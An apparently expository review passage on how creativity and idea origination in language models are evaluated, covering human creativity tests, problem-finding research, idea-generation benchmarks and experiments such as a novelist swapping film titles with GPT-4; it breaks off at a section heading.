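# Evaluating Creative and Conceptual Generation in Language Models

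## What counts as originating an idea, and how creativity is tested in people

Psychologists have tested creativity since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to produce ideas and scoring them. Researchers now give language models the same tests, along with similar newer ones. They want to learn, among other things, whether a model can find a worthwhile idea or only develop one that somebody gives it.

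*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, that shows why this is hard to tell. The model receives a list of mandatory elements, such as characters, objects, a core concept and a motivation, and writes a short story that uses them all. A very good story is evidence that the model can build a plot around given materials and carry it through to an ending. It is hardly any evidence that the model could have found a premise worth writing about, because the test's designers had already supplied most of the premise. The model might have been able to find one itself, but the test didn't require it to.

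### Novelty, value and the parts of creative work

Most psychologists who define creativity call a product creative when it is both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) justifies the second condition by noting that a meaningless string of letters can be new, but nobody would praise it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile defines a creative product slightly differently, as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, *Consensual Assessment*, 2011). Appropriateness depends on the task, so whoever sets the task also sets part of the standard. Someone who picks their own question has no such standard to meet, so a judge must decide whether the question was worth asking, which is usually harder than deciding whether an answer fits.

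Novelty also depends on a reference point. Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz worked it out independently. The philosopher Margaret Boden handles such cases by distinguishing ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. Being new to its creator is enough to make an idea creative, but this is hard to establish for a language model because an evaluator seldom knows everything in the training text. A premise that looks new may have appeared in a document the model trained on, a kind of exposure that evaluators call contamination.

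Some theorists require more of creativity than novelty and value. Simonton, in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), proposed three criteria modeled on patent law, which also requires an invention to be non-obvious. Others put conditions on the process, such as intentional agency. Runco, in *Review of the "Hard Problem" of AI*, rejects claims that AI can be creative, largely because people's creative processes are different. If he is right, no score for a finished product could settle whether a model is creative. But evaluators can still ask whether a good premise came from the model or from the person who wrote the instructions, and the answer matters whether or not they call it creativity.

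Answering that narrower question requires three terms. Framing is the choice of question, premise or approach for a piece of work. Execution is carrying out a framing someone has already specified. Selection is choosing among candidate framings or finished outputs. A novelist who decides to write about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark has framed a story. Writing the chapters is execution, and discarding four other premises or three of the five drafts is selection.

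The distinction resembles one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws between generating ideas, evaluating them and externalizing them (putting them into concrete form). Both distinctions have unclear boundaries. Psychologists use the term problem finding for discovering or formulating a problem, as opposed to solving one that somebody presents. Einstein and Infeld wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution." Yet a person can arrive at a problem by inventing it or by picking it from a list, and picking from a list is selection. Execution can also change the framing. Picasso made 61 sketches on the way to *Guernica*, and he probably developed part of the idea while making them.

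### Four levels of specification

Where framing ends and execution begins depends on the task. Even a person who is given a problem has to choose an approach, and that choice can be the most original part of the project. An evaluator therefore has to say how much the task supplied in advance. Four levels are enough for most purposes, and one hospital study can illustrate all of them.

| Level | What the task supplies | What remains to originate |
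|---|---|---|
| Topic | Drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals | A question worth asking, and then an approach and a plan |
| Question | Why do resistant bacteria persist on a ward for months after doctors stop prescribing the drug? | A possible explanation and a way to test it |
| Approach | Find out whether the gene for drug resistance travels with a gene for surviving disinfectant, so that daily cleaning preserves both | The design: which wards, which samples, what comparison |
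| Plan | Swab the sink drains on twelve wards every week for six months, change the disinfectant on six of them, and compare how quickly the resistance gene declines | Small decisions along the way, and sense enough to notice when something has gone wrong |

Someone who starts from the question and arrives at the disinfectant hypothesis has originated something, but has not shown that they would have noticed the puzzle. The claim that "the model came up with the idea" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator states the level of origination. Otherwise, the evaluator can call the same hypothesis origination or mere problem solving, whichever suits the argument.

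The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that nobody can act creatively by following an exact plan, because a creator has to begin partly ignorant of the end, the means or both. This is a reason to treat the bottom row differently from the rest, since a researcher with a full plan knows both. A researcher given only a question knows what would count as an answer but has to find the means, and for one given only a topic, the end is open too. Gaut adds that this kind of spontaneity comes in degrees, which fits the many real tasks that fall between two levels. LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that Schapiro and colleagues also describe, is clearly at the topic level, because the model receives a single scientific keyword and has to propose a research idea. The story benchmark is harder to place because its list of mandatory elements fixes much of a premise without quite stating one.

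A highly specified task can still lead to a major idea. Boden distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring the possibilities within an accepted set of rules, and changing the rules themselves. Her example of changing the rules is August Kekulé, who found the ring structure of benzene by dropping the assumption that a molecule must form an open chain. Any chemist could have taken up the question of benzene's structure, and Kekulé's originality lay in his approach. A person given only a topic and complete freedom, meanwhile, may well ask a dull question.

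### What the human tests ask people to do

The Alternate Uses Task comes from the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who separated divergent thinking, which produces many different answers, from convergent thinking, which looks for a single correct one. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, a study of word associations, cites the classic item: "What can you do with a brick?" In *The relationship between latent inhibition, divergent thinking, and eyewitness memory*, an experiment conducted in Spanish, participants saw pictures of a lunch box, a sock and a sponge for two minutes each and typed every use they could think of. The experimenters counted the answers (fluency) and the categories they fell into (flexibility), and scored how rare each answer was (originality). A participant who suggested using the lunch box as a drum, and filling it with rice to make a maraca, earned two points for fluency and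 one for flexibility. Guilford regarded divergent production as one component of creative ability. The task measures that component through answers to a set question, so participants get no credit for thinking of a different question.

E. Paul Torrance built the best-known battery of divergent-thinking tests in the 1960s, based on Guilford's model. It has a verbal form and a drawing form. *The Impact of Emotional Intelligence on Domain-Specific Creativity* uses one of the verbal items, which gives people ten minutes to list interesting and unusual uses for cardboard boxes. Torrance wanted to identify creative potential, and schools have used his tests to choose children for gifted programmes. According to ASCD's *We Can Trust Creativity Tests*, he claimed that a high level of the abilities he tested makes a person more likely to behave creatively but does not guarantee it.

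Researchers have long disputed whether the tests do even that much. The main evidence comes from Torrance's follow-up of pupils from two elementary schools and a high school in Minneapolis. Baer (2011), in *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us*, objects that the outcomes were the former pupils' own lists of achievements and aspirations, so a talent for making lists could raise scores on both the test and the outcome measure. He also gave 50 eighth-graders an unusual-uses item and had experts rate things the students had made. The correlation was 0.34 for stories and close to zero for poems. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation.) Torrance himself had found a correlation of only 0.06 between his verbal and drawing forms, which counts against treating the two as tests of one general ability. Baer wrote as one side of a debate, says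 that he did not try to be balanced, and concedes that his study was small. His central complaint still seems right, which is that self-reports are a poor substitute for actual creative work and the dispute needs large studies that compare test scores with such work.

Word-association tests rest on a different theory, Sarnoff Mednick's view that creative thinking joins elements that are far apart in memory. In the Remote Associates Test, which he published with Martha Mednick, people are given three words and must find a fourth that connects them. The answer for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" is "cheese". The Mednicks meant the score to indicate creative potential, but each item has one correct answer and so tests convergent thinking. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, by Olson, Nahas and colleagues, presents the newer Divergent Association Task, in which people name ten nouns that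 are as different from each other as possible. A computer scores the list by semantic distance, which is how far apart the words are in a numerical representation of meaning.

Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task as a quick, objective stand-in for slower measures of creativity, and in people it does agree with some of them. Schapiro and colleagues note that its scores correlate with scores on the Alternate Uses Task at between 0.32 and 0.51. Alternate Uses scores, in turn, correlate with people's self-reported creative achievement at about 0.17 to 0.22, so they account for roughly 3 to 5 percent of the variation in it. This indirect link is too weak to support much. Olson said in Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

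Amabile wanted to know how circumstances affect the creativity of ordinary people. *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012) explains that tests that bring out differences between individuals get in the way of this, so she needed tasks that demand little special skill and a way to rate what people made. In her best-known task, participants get about fifteen minutes, glue and a set of coloured paper shapes to make a collage that "makes them feel silly". In another, they write a short poem whose first line the experimenter provides. Judges who know the field then rate the products for creativity. They work alone, in different random orders, without training or a rubric, and compare the products with each other rather than with the masterpieces of the genre. In this method, called consensual assessment, a product counts as creative to the extent that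 suitable judges independently agree that it is.

Amabile's early experiments used the method to compare two conditions. University students who expected art experts to evaluate their collages generally made less creative ones than students who expected no evaluation. Amabile did not design the ratings to predict anyone's career.

Of these methods, consensual assessment comes closest to separating originality from craft, because Hennessey and colleagues advise researchers to collect separate ratings of technical quality. But both ratings describe the finished product and don't show where its good idea came from. This does no harm when every participant receives the same first line, since the line can't favour anyone. It would matter a great deal if those participants were compared with someone who had written the whole poem.

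### Why validity in people does not carry over to models

A creativity test is valid when its scores correlate with creative achievement outside the test, and Schapiro and colleagues stress that this correlation must hold within the population that takes the test. They give the digit-span test, in which people repeat back strings of numbers, as an analogy. It is informative about people because human working memory is small, but giving it to a computer would be pointless.

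Creativity tests can fail in the same way. A two-minute limit constrains a person listing uses for a sponge, but a language model can extend its list with little extra computation, so a long list means something different in each case. The problem is more striking in the Divergent Association Task. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that builds a list of words by their measured distances, and it scored 94.1, against a human average of 78.4. This doesn't show that the algorithm is more creative than people, because it only maximizes the quantity that the scorer computes, while a person's high score presumably reflects something about how that person searches memory.

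Contamination is a further problem, because the classic items and many answers to them appear in published work that a model may have trained on. Scores may also reflect general ability. Among people, divergent-thinking scores correlate with intelligence at up to 0.37, and researchers normally remove that overlap statistically before they say that a test measures creativity. They need to do the same with models, or the "creativity" score may only measure general competence. The tests may still be useful for models, but researchers have to validate them afresh against the stories or research ideas that models actually produce, and the human evidence they would otherwise rely on is modest.

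### Sampling, prompts and model judges

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while higher settings give less likely tokens more of a chance. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, set the temperature to 1 so that repeated queries would give different responses.

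A model's answer is one of many it could have given to the same prompt. Output diversity is how much the answers differ when a researcher runs the same prompt many times, and it is separate from how inventive any one answer is. The number of answers sampled also affects who deserves the credit. If a researcher samples fifty premises and submits the best, the model generated it and the researcher selected it. Fifty answers from one model are also not equivalent to answers from fifty people, because each person would bring a different history to the task.

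The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. Besides the task, it may contain examples, constraints, a role to play or the text of published papers, and any of these can unintentionally raise the level of specification. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which the stated goal is to make language models more reliable on unfamiliar reasoning problems. A search tool adds three papers to the prompt, each about a different technique for improving a model's reasoning, and the resulting hypothesis is to combine the three techniques. Although the task is nominally question-level, the search tool has supplied most of the approach, and the model has only decided to combine the techniques.

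A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. Sawicki and colleagues had models rate sets of poems from 1 to 5 and rank them. They say the procedure was inspired by consensual assessment but does not strictly follow it, because their "judges" were repeated queries to a model, not independent experts. In the story benchmark, several models score each story using a rubric of about eighteen questions, which cover the quality of the narrative and whether the mandatory elements are adequately represented, so a story that left out those elements would lose marks even if it had a better premise.

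## Choosing tasks that leave the question open

In all the human tests described so far, somebody else sets the task. A few psychologists tried instead to watch people decide what to work on, and their studies come closer than other human research to measuring framing directly.

### Watching artists before they drew

In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi at the University of Chicago placed problems on a continuum from presented to discovered. A presented problem comes with a formulation, a known method and an agreed standard for a good answer. A discovered problem has none of these, so the person must first work out what the problem is. An algebra exercise is near the presented end, and a painter's empty canvas is near the discovered end.

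Their best-known experiment, from 1971, took place in a studio at a leading art school. Csikszentmihalyi (2014) reprinted it in *The Systems Model of Creativity*. Thirty-one male students came in one at a time and found 27 objects on a table, including a velvet hat, a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a gearshift. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew them, with no time limit. An observer took notes and photographs.

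The experimenters scored what each student did before he started to draw. They counted the objects he handled, measured how unusual his choices were compared with the other students', and rated how closely he explored the objects. These three measures made up a problem-formulation score. A student who only carried objects from one table to the other got the lowest exploration rating, and one who felt an object's weight and also tried looking through the prism or folding the hat got the highest. Five artists and critics, who did not know whose drawing was whose, then rated the finished works separately for originality, craftsmanship and overall value.

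The formulation score correlated at 0.54 with originality, 0.40 with overall value and 0.28 with craftsmanship. With only 31 students, the craftsmanship correlation could easily be due to chance. The experimenters also scored exploration during the drawing, such as rearranging the objects or adding things that were not on the table. That score correlated less strongly with originality, at 0.38. It correlated at only 0.34 with the formulation score, so students who explored a lot beforehand did not always keep exploring once they began drawing.

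This is roughly what we would expect if framing and craft differ, but the ratings did not separate them cleanly. Originality correlated at 0.76 with craftsmanship and at 0.90 with overall value. When Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels removed the overlap statistically, the correlation between formulation and originality rose to 0.67, while the correlation between formulation and craftsmanship fell to −0.24. Estimates like these are unstable in a small sample with such highly correlated ratings, so their direction is more informative than their size. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels also warned against concluding that handling many objects causes originality. They saw the handling as an outward sign of decisions that artists usually make in their heads.

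The task was also only partly open, because it supplied the genre and all the objects. Still, most of the students (23 of 31) said that it differed little, if at all, from their usual way of working. However, Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and found a negative relationship between problem formulation and problem solving.

The students' later careers seemed to support the original finding. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of them five years after graduation and found that the problem finders had been far more successful. Of the 11 who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art. But a follow-up of the school's former students at 18 years was harder to interpret. Some of the most promising were working in real estate or remodeling houses. Women in the wider study had scored higher than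 men on the creativity tests and received better ratings from their teachers, yet none was exhibiting, while at least six men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that creativity alone could not explain whose work succeeds. Career success is therefore a poor check on a measure of framing, since it also depends on whom the art world chooses to support.

### How separate is problem finding?

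Later researchers moved from studios to written tasks. In 1988, Runco and Okuda compared presented problems with discovered ones and found that people produced significantly more ideas for the discovered problems. This may simply be because people who choose their own problem can choose one they have a lot to say about. In a 1991 study with Berger, Runco and Okuda reported that problem finding was the best predictor of creative accomplishments. Its correlations with the creativity measures ranged from 0.12 to 0.51 in a sample of about 77.

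Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues studied problem construction, which means giving structure to a badly defined situation before trying to solve it. For example, a manager whose nurses keep resigning might treat the problem as one of pay, night shifts or a bullying supervisor, and each choice leads to different solutions. Their results were mixed. A 1996 study by Mumford's group, with about 125 participants, reported forty correlations between problem-construction and creativity measures, ranging from −0.20 to 0.24. About a dozen were negative. In a 1997 study by Reiter-Palmon's group, with about 195 participants, the correlations were as high as 0.34 and only one was below zero.

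These figures come from Abdulla's *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding...* (2016), and the three sample sizes are estimates from its confidence intervals. Abdulla combined 196 correlations from 40 studies with 6,649 participants. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.32. The published version, *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018), gives the same result. One large study reported a correlation of 0.99, which is hard to believe for two different psychological measures. Without it, the average falls to 0.196, and problem finding accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in creativity scores.

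The correlation varied widely around this modest average. It was 0.36 in studies of writing, about 0.20 in art, 0.16 in science and mathematics, and 0.09 for social problems. Chance explains almost none of the variation between results. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated several correlations from the same participants as independent. A statistical check also found the lopsided pattern that can appear when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

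A low correlation could mean that problem finding is a distinct skill, but it could also mean that the tests of problem finding are noisy, or that different researchers are measuring different things under one name. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need reliable measures of both framing and execution, and would have to show that each predicts something the other doesn't. Only the art-school study comes close to this, and it is small. The human research shows that evaluators can observe framing separately from the finished product, but it has not established that framing is a separate ability.

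Abdulla and colleagues called for tests with ill-defined problems, because existing divergent-thinking tests give test-takers the problem to solve. Most tests of language models have the same limitation.

### What the prompt already supplies

Long before language models, the psychologist Herbert Simon wrote a program that, given the right information, could reproduce famous scientific discoveries in minutes, including the elliptical orbits of the planets. He concluded that creativity was just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. The original scientists had to decide which information mattered, whereas the program was given that information and a method for using it.

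The same objection applies to a language model whenever the prompt contains the part of the work that an evaluator wants to credit to the model. Three tests show how much prompts can differ. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LiveIdeaBench, in which the prompt supplies a single keyword. In AInstein (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes a solution to a research problem taken from a published paper. For the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, introduced in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), models wrote stories from plot summaries. The table lists these tests with two from the previous section, starting with the most open task.

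| Test | What the prompt supplies | Level of specification | What the model still has to originate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveIdeaBench | One scientific keyword | Topic | A question and an approach |
| Alternate Uses Task | An everyday object and the question of what else it could be used for | Question | The uses |
| AInstein | A research problem with the published solution removed | Question | A method |
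| Story benchmark with mandatory elements | Characters, objects, a core concept and a motivation | Between question and approach | A plot that connects them |
| Torrance Test of Creative Writing | A summary of a published story | Approach | Scenes, voice and detail |

The table classifies individual prompts, so a test can move to another row if its instructions change. For instance, "Write a story about grief" is a topic-level task, but a reworded prompt could belong in another row even if it still asks for a story.

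LiveIdeaBench prompts models with single keywords, drawn from a set of 1,180 across 22 scientific fields. Ruan and colleagues chose such short prompts because other benchmarks give models abstracts or whole papers, which makes it hard to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of the material supplied. They tested over 40 models and had other models score the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity. A fourth score, fluency, reflects how much the ideas for one keyword differ from each other. They calculate the fifth, flexibility, from the other four, so it differs from flexibility in the human tests.

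General benchmark results predicted these scores poorly. The fairly small QwQ-32B-preview did about as well as a much stronger version of Claude. Ruan and colleagues infer that generating ideas may require different training from general problem solving. They may be right, but a noisy or idiosyncratic score would also correlate poorly with other benchmarks. A one-word prompt lets the model choose the question, but none of the five scores directly measures whether the question was worth choosing. A model could propose a clear, feasible and unusual study that nobody has reason to carry out.

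### A story test that gave away the plot

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing is carefully designed, which makes the mismatch between its two groups of writers more instructive. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to apply Torrance's four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) to finished stories. Fluency in Torrance's sense does not transfer easily to a single story, so eight creative-writing experts proposed new criteria under the old headings, which resulted in 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts reading each story. Professional authors wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36.

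The professionals' stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests on average, Claude's about 30 percent, and ChatGPT's 9 percent. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests and fairly strongly on the total number a story passed. The results seem to be a sound record of how well the models of 2023 wrote fiction, but they provide little evidence about models released since then.

The 48 stories formed twelve groups of four, each with one plot. In each group, a professional came up with the plot and wrote a story, and three models each wrote one from a summary of the professional's story. The professionals and the models therefore did different tasks, and it is unclear which of them this favors. The models received a plot that had already worked in a published story, but without the details that made it work, and they could not choose a plot that suited them better.

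The models did hardly any framing, so their low pass rates don't measure how good they were at it, and a pass rate of 85 percent wouldn't have either. Chakrabarty and colleagues judged only the finished story, partly because nobody can observe a model's creative process in an interpretable way. This is reasonable, but the scores, like those from consensual assessment, don't show who supplied the premise. A fairer comparison would have professional writers work from the same summaries, or let both people and models choose their own plots.

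### AInstein and the well-posed problem

AInstein also begins with finished human work but removes the solution. A model reads a paper's abstract and writes a problem statement that should not reveal the paper's solution. A second model, the solver, sees only this statement and proposes a method. Critics review the proposal, and the solver revises it until they accept it or the attempts run out.

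Mishra and colleagues applied this procedure to 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70 to 79 percent of the problems according to one model judge and 82 to 88 percent according to another. Success means that the judge rated the proposal as feasible and as addressing the problem. Nobody implemented the proposals. The solver rediscovered the published method in only 14 to 19 percent of cases.

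Mishra and colleagues also asked 20 AI researchers to compare model and published solutions to problems from the following year's conference, without telling them which was which. Leaving out ties, the researchers preferred the model's solution 73.5 percent of the time for how well it solved the problem and 65.2 percent for originality. There was no significant difference in feasibility. The researchers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they too were judging proposals that nobody had tried.

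Mishra and colleagues conclude from the high success rate and low rediscovery rate that the models were solving problems and not just recalling answers. The low rediscovery rate is evidence against a model having memorized the particular paper, but not against it having used a standard method from elsewhere, which happened in one of their own examples. The problem there was how to improve a type of neural network's estimates of its own uncertainty on small devices. The published paper borrowed a technique inspired by neuroscience, while both models proposed well-established probabilistic methods.

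The results concern problem solving, not problem finding. Human researchers had noticed each problem and judged it worth a paper, and the solver received it already well formulated. The statements may also contain hints. One describes the problem of representing hierarchies in an artificial memory, given that Euclidean representations distort tree-like structures. The published solution used hyperbolic geometry, and so did the solutions from two models, which Mishra and colleagues count as a clean rediscovery. But although the statement doesn't give the solution, it narrows the search to a few candidates. Anyone who reads that Euclidean geometry is the trouble will start looking for another geometry, and hyperbolic space is a well-known choice for trees.

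### Asking a model to change the question

A more direct test of framing is to give a model someone's question and ask for a different way of seeing it. In *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?* (2026), Sood, Wan and colleagues tried this with seven research students. Each student spent over an hour taking notes on papers relevant to their project, then wrote down three open questions from the project. GPT-OSS-120B answered each question three times under each of three prompts.

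The first prompt contained only the student's research interest and question. The second added the notes and summaries of the papers. The third kept that material and took the model through four steps adapted from the design theorist Kees Dorst: examine earlier attempts at the problem, find the contradiction that makes it hard, set the problem aside to look at its context, and propose a new frame.

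This produced 189 answers, 63 for each prompt. The students marked 29 of the reframing answers as interesting, compared with 17 for each of the other two prompts. Of the 21 answers that students ranked in their top three, 11 came from the reframing prompt and only three from the prompt with the same notes but no steps. Five students said their favorite answers had made them rethink their questions to some extent.

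The result is promising, but it comes from only seven students. Each student also had to end up with exactly nine interesting answers, and one who had found only five lowered their standard to reach nine. More importantly, an interesting answer may not change the question. Sood and colleagues found that some favorites introduced an unfamiliar idea or challenged the student's approach, while others mainly reassured students that they were on the right track. Only the unfamiliar or challenging answers are very relevant to reframing, and nobody followed up with the students to see whether their research changed.

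Sood and colleagues also cite a much larger 2025 study, in which Shin and colleagues had over 280 designers reframe problems with help from language models. The help did not improve the quality of the designers' frames, whichever of three methods they used. This result doesn't strictly conflict with the smaller study, which measured interest rather than quality, but it is a good reason not to treat interest as a substitute for quality.

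### How to write an open task

To test whether a model can find a good research question about drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals, an evaluator could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the level of specification and write down everything that the task will supply at that level. Here it is a topic, so the instructions may mention resistant bacteria but not the puzzle of why they persist after doctors stop prescribing a drug.

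2. Start from material that existed before anyone had framed the problem. A summary of a finished paper is risky even without its solution, because its authors have already decided which facts matter. Ward records would be better, provided that they are not too well chosen. A file that contains only infection rates and cleaning schedules practically proposes that cleaning affects infection. The evaluator should include staffing, admissions and plumbing repairs as well, and leave the model to decide what is relevant.

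3. Remove hints from the instructions. Clauses that begin with "given that" deserve particular suspicion, as do sample answers and lists of suitable methods. The answer form can be a hint too, since one with boxes for "treatment" and "control group" asks for an experiment whether or not an experiment is the best idea. A plain instruction would be: "Propose a question that these records raise and that would be worth a year of a research team's time. Explain why in a few sentences."

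4. Check for leaks before running the test. If the evaluator has a particular framing in mind, a few specialists who don't know it can read the task and guess what it is. Others can guess from the topic alone. If readers of the full task guess right much more often, it is giving the framing away.

5. Write a rubric that would be fair to a question the evaluator hasn't thought of. It can ask whether the question is new to specialists, whether the answer would matter and whether anyone could find it out. It should not give points for mentioning disinfectant. Neither the model nor any critic that helps it revise should see the rubric, because a detailed one can supply much of the answer. When Mishra and colleagues showed the scoring criteria to a solver and its critic on a benchmark of research plans, scores rose by 23 to 26 percent, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the better methods that did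 not reveal them. Criteria that the model wrote for itself missed about 30 percent of the real ones, mostly requirements specific to the problem, such as named techniques.

6. Give human participants the same records and the same freedom. They should also submit the same number of questions as the model, and the evaluator should decide in advance who picks the best one. Otherwise a person's single attempt may end up competing with the best of fifty.

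7. Collect the question before any work on it begins, just as Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi scored their students before the drawing started. Judges can then rate it without seeing a polished study built on top of it. If the model later changes its question, the evaluator should keep both versions, because the second may be better for reasons that only came up during the work.

An open task is harder to score than a closed one because people may answer different questions, leaving little common basis for comparison. Even in the art-school study, where every student chose from the same 27 objects, individual judges agreed only weakly about originality, and their ratings reached a reliability of 0.69 only when all five were combined. Evaluators who use open tasks should therefore plan for more judges.

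## Comparing idea sources while holding execution fixed

An open task can show which framings a model produces, but not how good they are. Testing a framing requires carrying it out, and the result then also depends on the executor. Researchers therefore give framings from different sources to the same executor, or to randomly assigned executors. If one source's projects still turn out better, differences in the executors' skill are an unlikely explanation.

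### The crossed design

A crossed design pairs every source of framings with every executor. With a person and a model in each role, there are four combinations. Suppose that each combination produces a batch of research projects, and that judges who don't know who did what score them from 1 to 10. The averages in this example are invented:

| | Human executes | Model executes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human framing** | 8 | 6 |
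| **Model framing** | 7 | 4 |

The standard analysis treats each project's score as a sum:

score = average + framing effect + execution effect + interaction + error

The average of the four cells is 6.25. Human framings average 7 across the two executors and model framings average 5.5, so the framing effect is 1.5 points. Human execution averages 7.5 and model execution averages 5, so the execution effect is 2.5 points. In this example, the score depends more on who executes the idea than on who framed it.

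A human framing adds 1 point when a human does the work (8 against 7) and 2 points when the model does (6 against 4). If the score depended only on those two effects, it would add 1.5 points in both cases. This dependence on the executor is the interaction. Perhaps the human executor notices and works around the flaws in a weak framing, while the model follows it as given. The score in the top left cell is the overall average plus half of each main effect, minus a quarter of a point for the interaction: 6.25 + 0.75 + 1.25 − 0.25 = 8. The main effects are halved because the average lies midway between the two sources and the two executors. Error covers anything else that changes an individual project's score, such as a lucky result or a harsh judge.

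Now suppose we see only the 8 and the 4, as we would if a person and a model each did a whole project alone. The gap of 4 points is the sum of the framing effect and the execution effect, but we can't divide it between them using only these two scores. If human framings scored 8 even when the model executed them, and model framings scored 4 even when a person executed them, framing would account for the entire gap. If those two scores were swapped, execution would account for all of it. A developer who wanted to improve the model would need to know which of these was true.

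The interaction is also harder to measure than the main effects. Suppose that each cell contains 25 projects and that individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, or typical chance deviation, is then 0.4 both for each cell and for the framing effect, so a framing effect of 1.5 would stand out. But the interaction, which is the difference between a framing effect of 2 points with one executor and 1 point with the other, has a standard error of 0.8, so it could easily be chance even with a hundred projects. It could also come from the rating scale. If judges seldom give anything more than 8, a good framing can't raise a good executor's scores by much.

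A further control is to give the executor an empty idea. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model supplies ideas and another executes them. The executor did about as well with an empty idea as it did working alone, while specific ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced substantial gains. This rules out stopping to ask for help as the cause of the gains.

Few studies test all four combinations of human or model ideas with human or model execution, mainly because human execution is slow and expensive. Short fiction is an exception, since a writer can finish a piece in a reasonable time.

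### A novelist and GPT-4 swap titles

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist who writes in Spanish. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles, including the opponent's. This avoids the mismatch in the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, where only the models had to work from somebody else's plot.

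GPT-4 wrote every synopsis in both Spanish and English, which brought the total to 180 texts. Six critics and literary scholars rated the texts from 0 to 3 on several qualities without being told who wrote them. Pron scored much higher than GPT-4, so the execution gap was large in early 2024. His average for creativity was 1.94, about twice GPT-4's in either language. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, against 0.63 for GPT-4's English texts and 0.36 for its Spanish ones.

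The experts also rated Pron's titles significantly higher than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's writing scored higher when it used them. Its scores rose by 57 percent for originality of style (p = 0.01), 45 percent for suitability for an anthology (p = 0.01) and 30 percent for seeming to have a voice of its own (p = 0.03). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the source of the title had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The attractiveness of GPT-4's themes also improved significantly (p = 0.04). The attractiveness of its style rose by 30 percent, just short of significance (p = 0.06).

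The p-value for creativity itself was 0.15, so the test does not support Marco and colleagues' conclusion that Pron's titles made GPT-4's texts "significantly more creative". The significant results also call for some caution, because a standard correction for multiple comparisons across six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and even the p-values of 0.01 would be borderline. GPT-4's style scores were also so low that a gain of 57 percent amounts to only two or three tenths of a point.

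Pron's texts scored slightly higher with GPT-4's titles than with his own, by 9 percent for creativity and 10 percent for originality of theme. He said he disliked GPT-4's titles and "tried to take them in completely different directions". The interaction resembles the one in the invented example but is more extreme, because Pron's titles helped the model but not Pron himself.

Pron's remark also shows how little a title settles. A title gives a writer even less to work with than most topics do, so both writers had to do nearly all of the framing themselves, and Pron did more of it when the title was poor. Marco and colleagues conclude that even a short title amounts to co-authorship, but part of the benefit could have come from how the synopses were judged. The experts saw the title above each synopsis and rated both, so a good title may have improved their opinion of the synopsis. Hiding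 the titles from half of the judges would have tested this.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which reuses the data, lists the single human author and the single model among the study's limitations. Nobody seems to have repeated the title swap with a stronger model. Later work has compared execution instead. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words by models and by writers with degrees in creative writing. In one condition the models received the same instructions as the writers, and in another the researchers had also trained them on the complete works of the author they were imitating. According to *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling assistant, expert readers judging blind found that models trained this way successfully imitated particular authors' prose. GPT-4's poor results are therefore an outdated measure of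 how well models write. It is unknown whether a newer model would still gain from a novelist's titles, and it might gain less if it had learned to write well from a bad title, as Pron did.

### Forty-three researchers carry out assigned ideas

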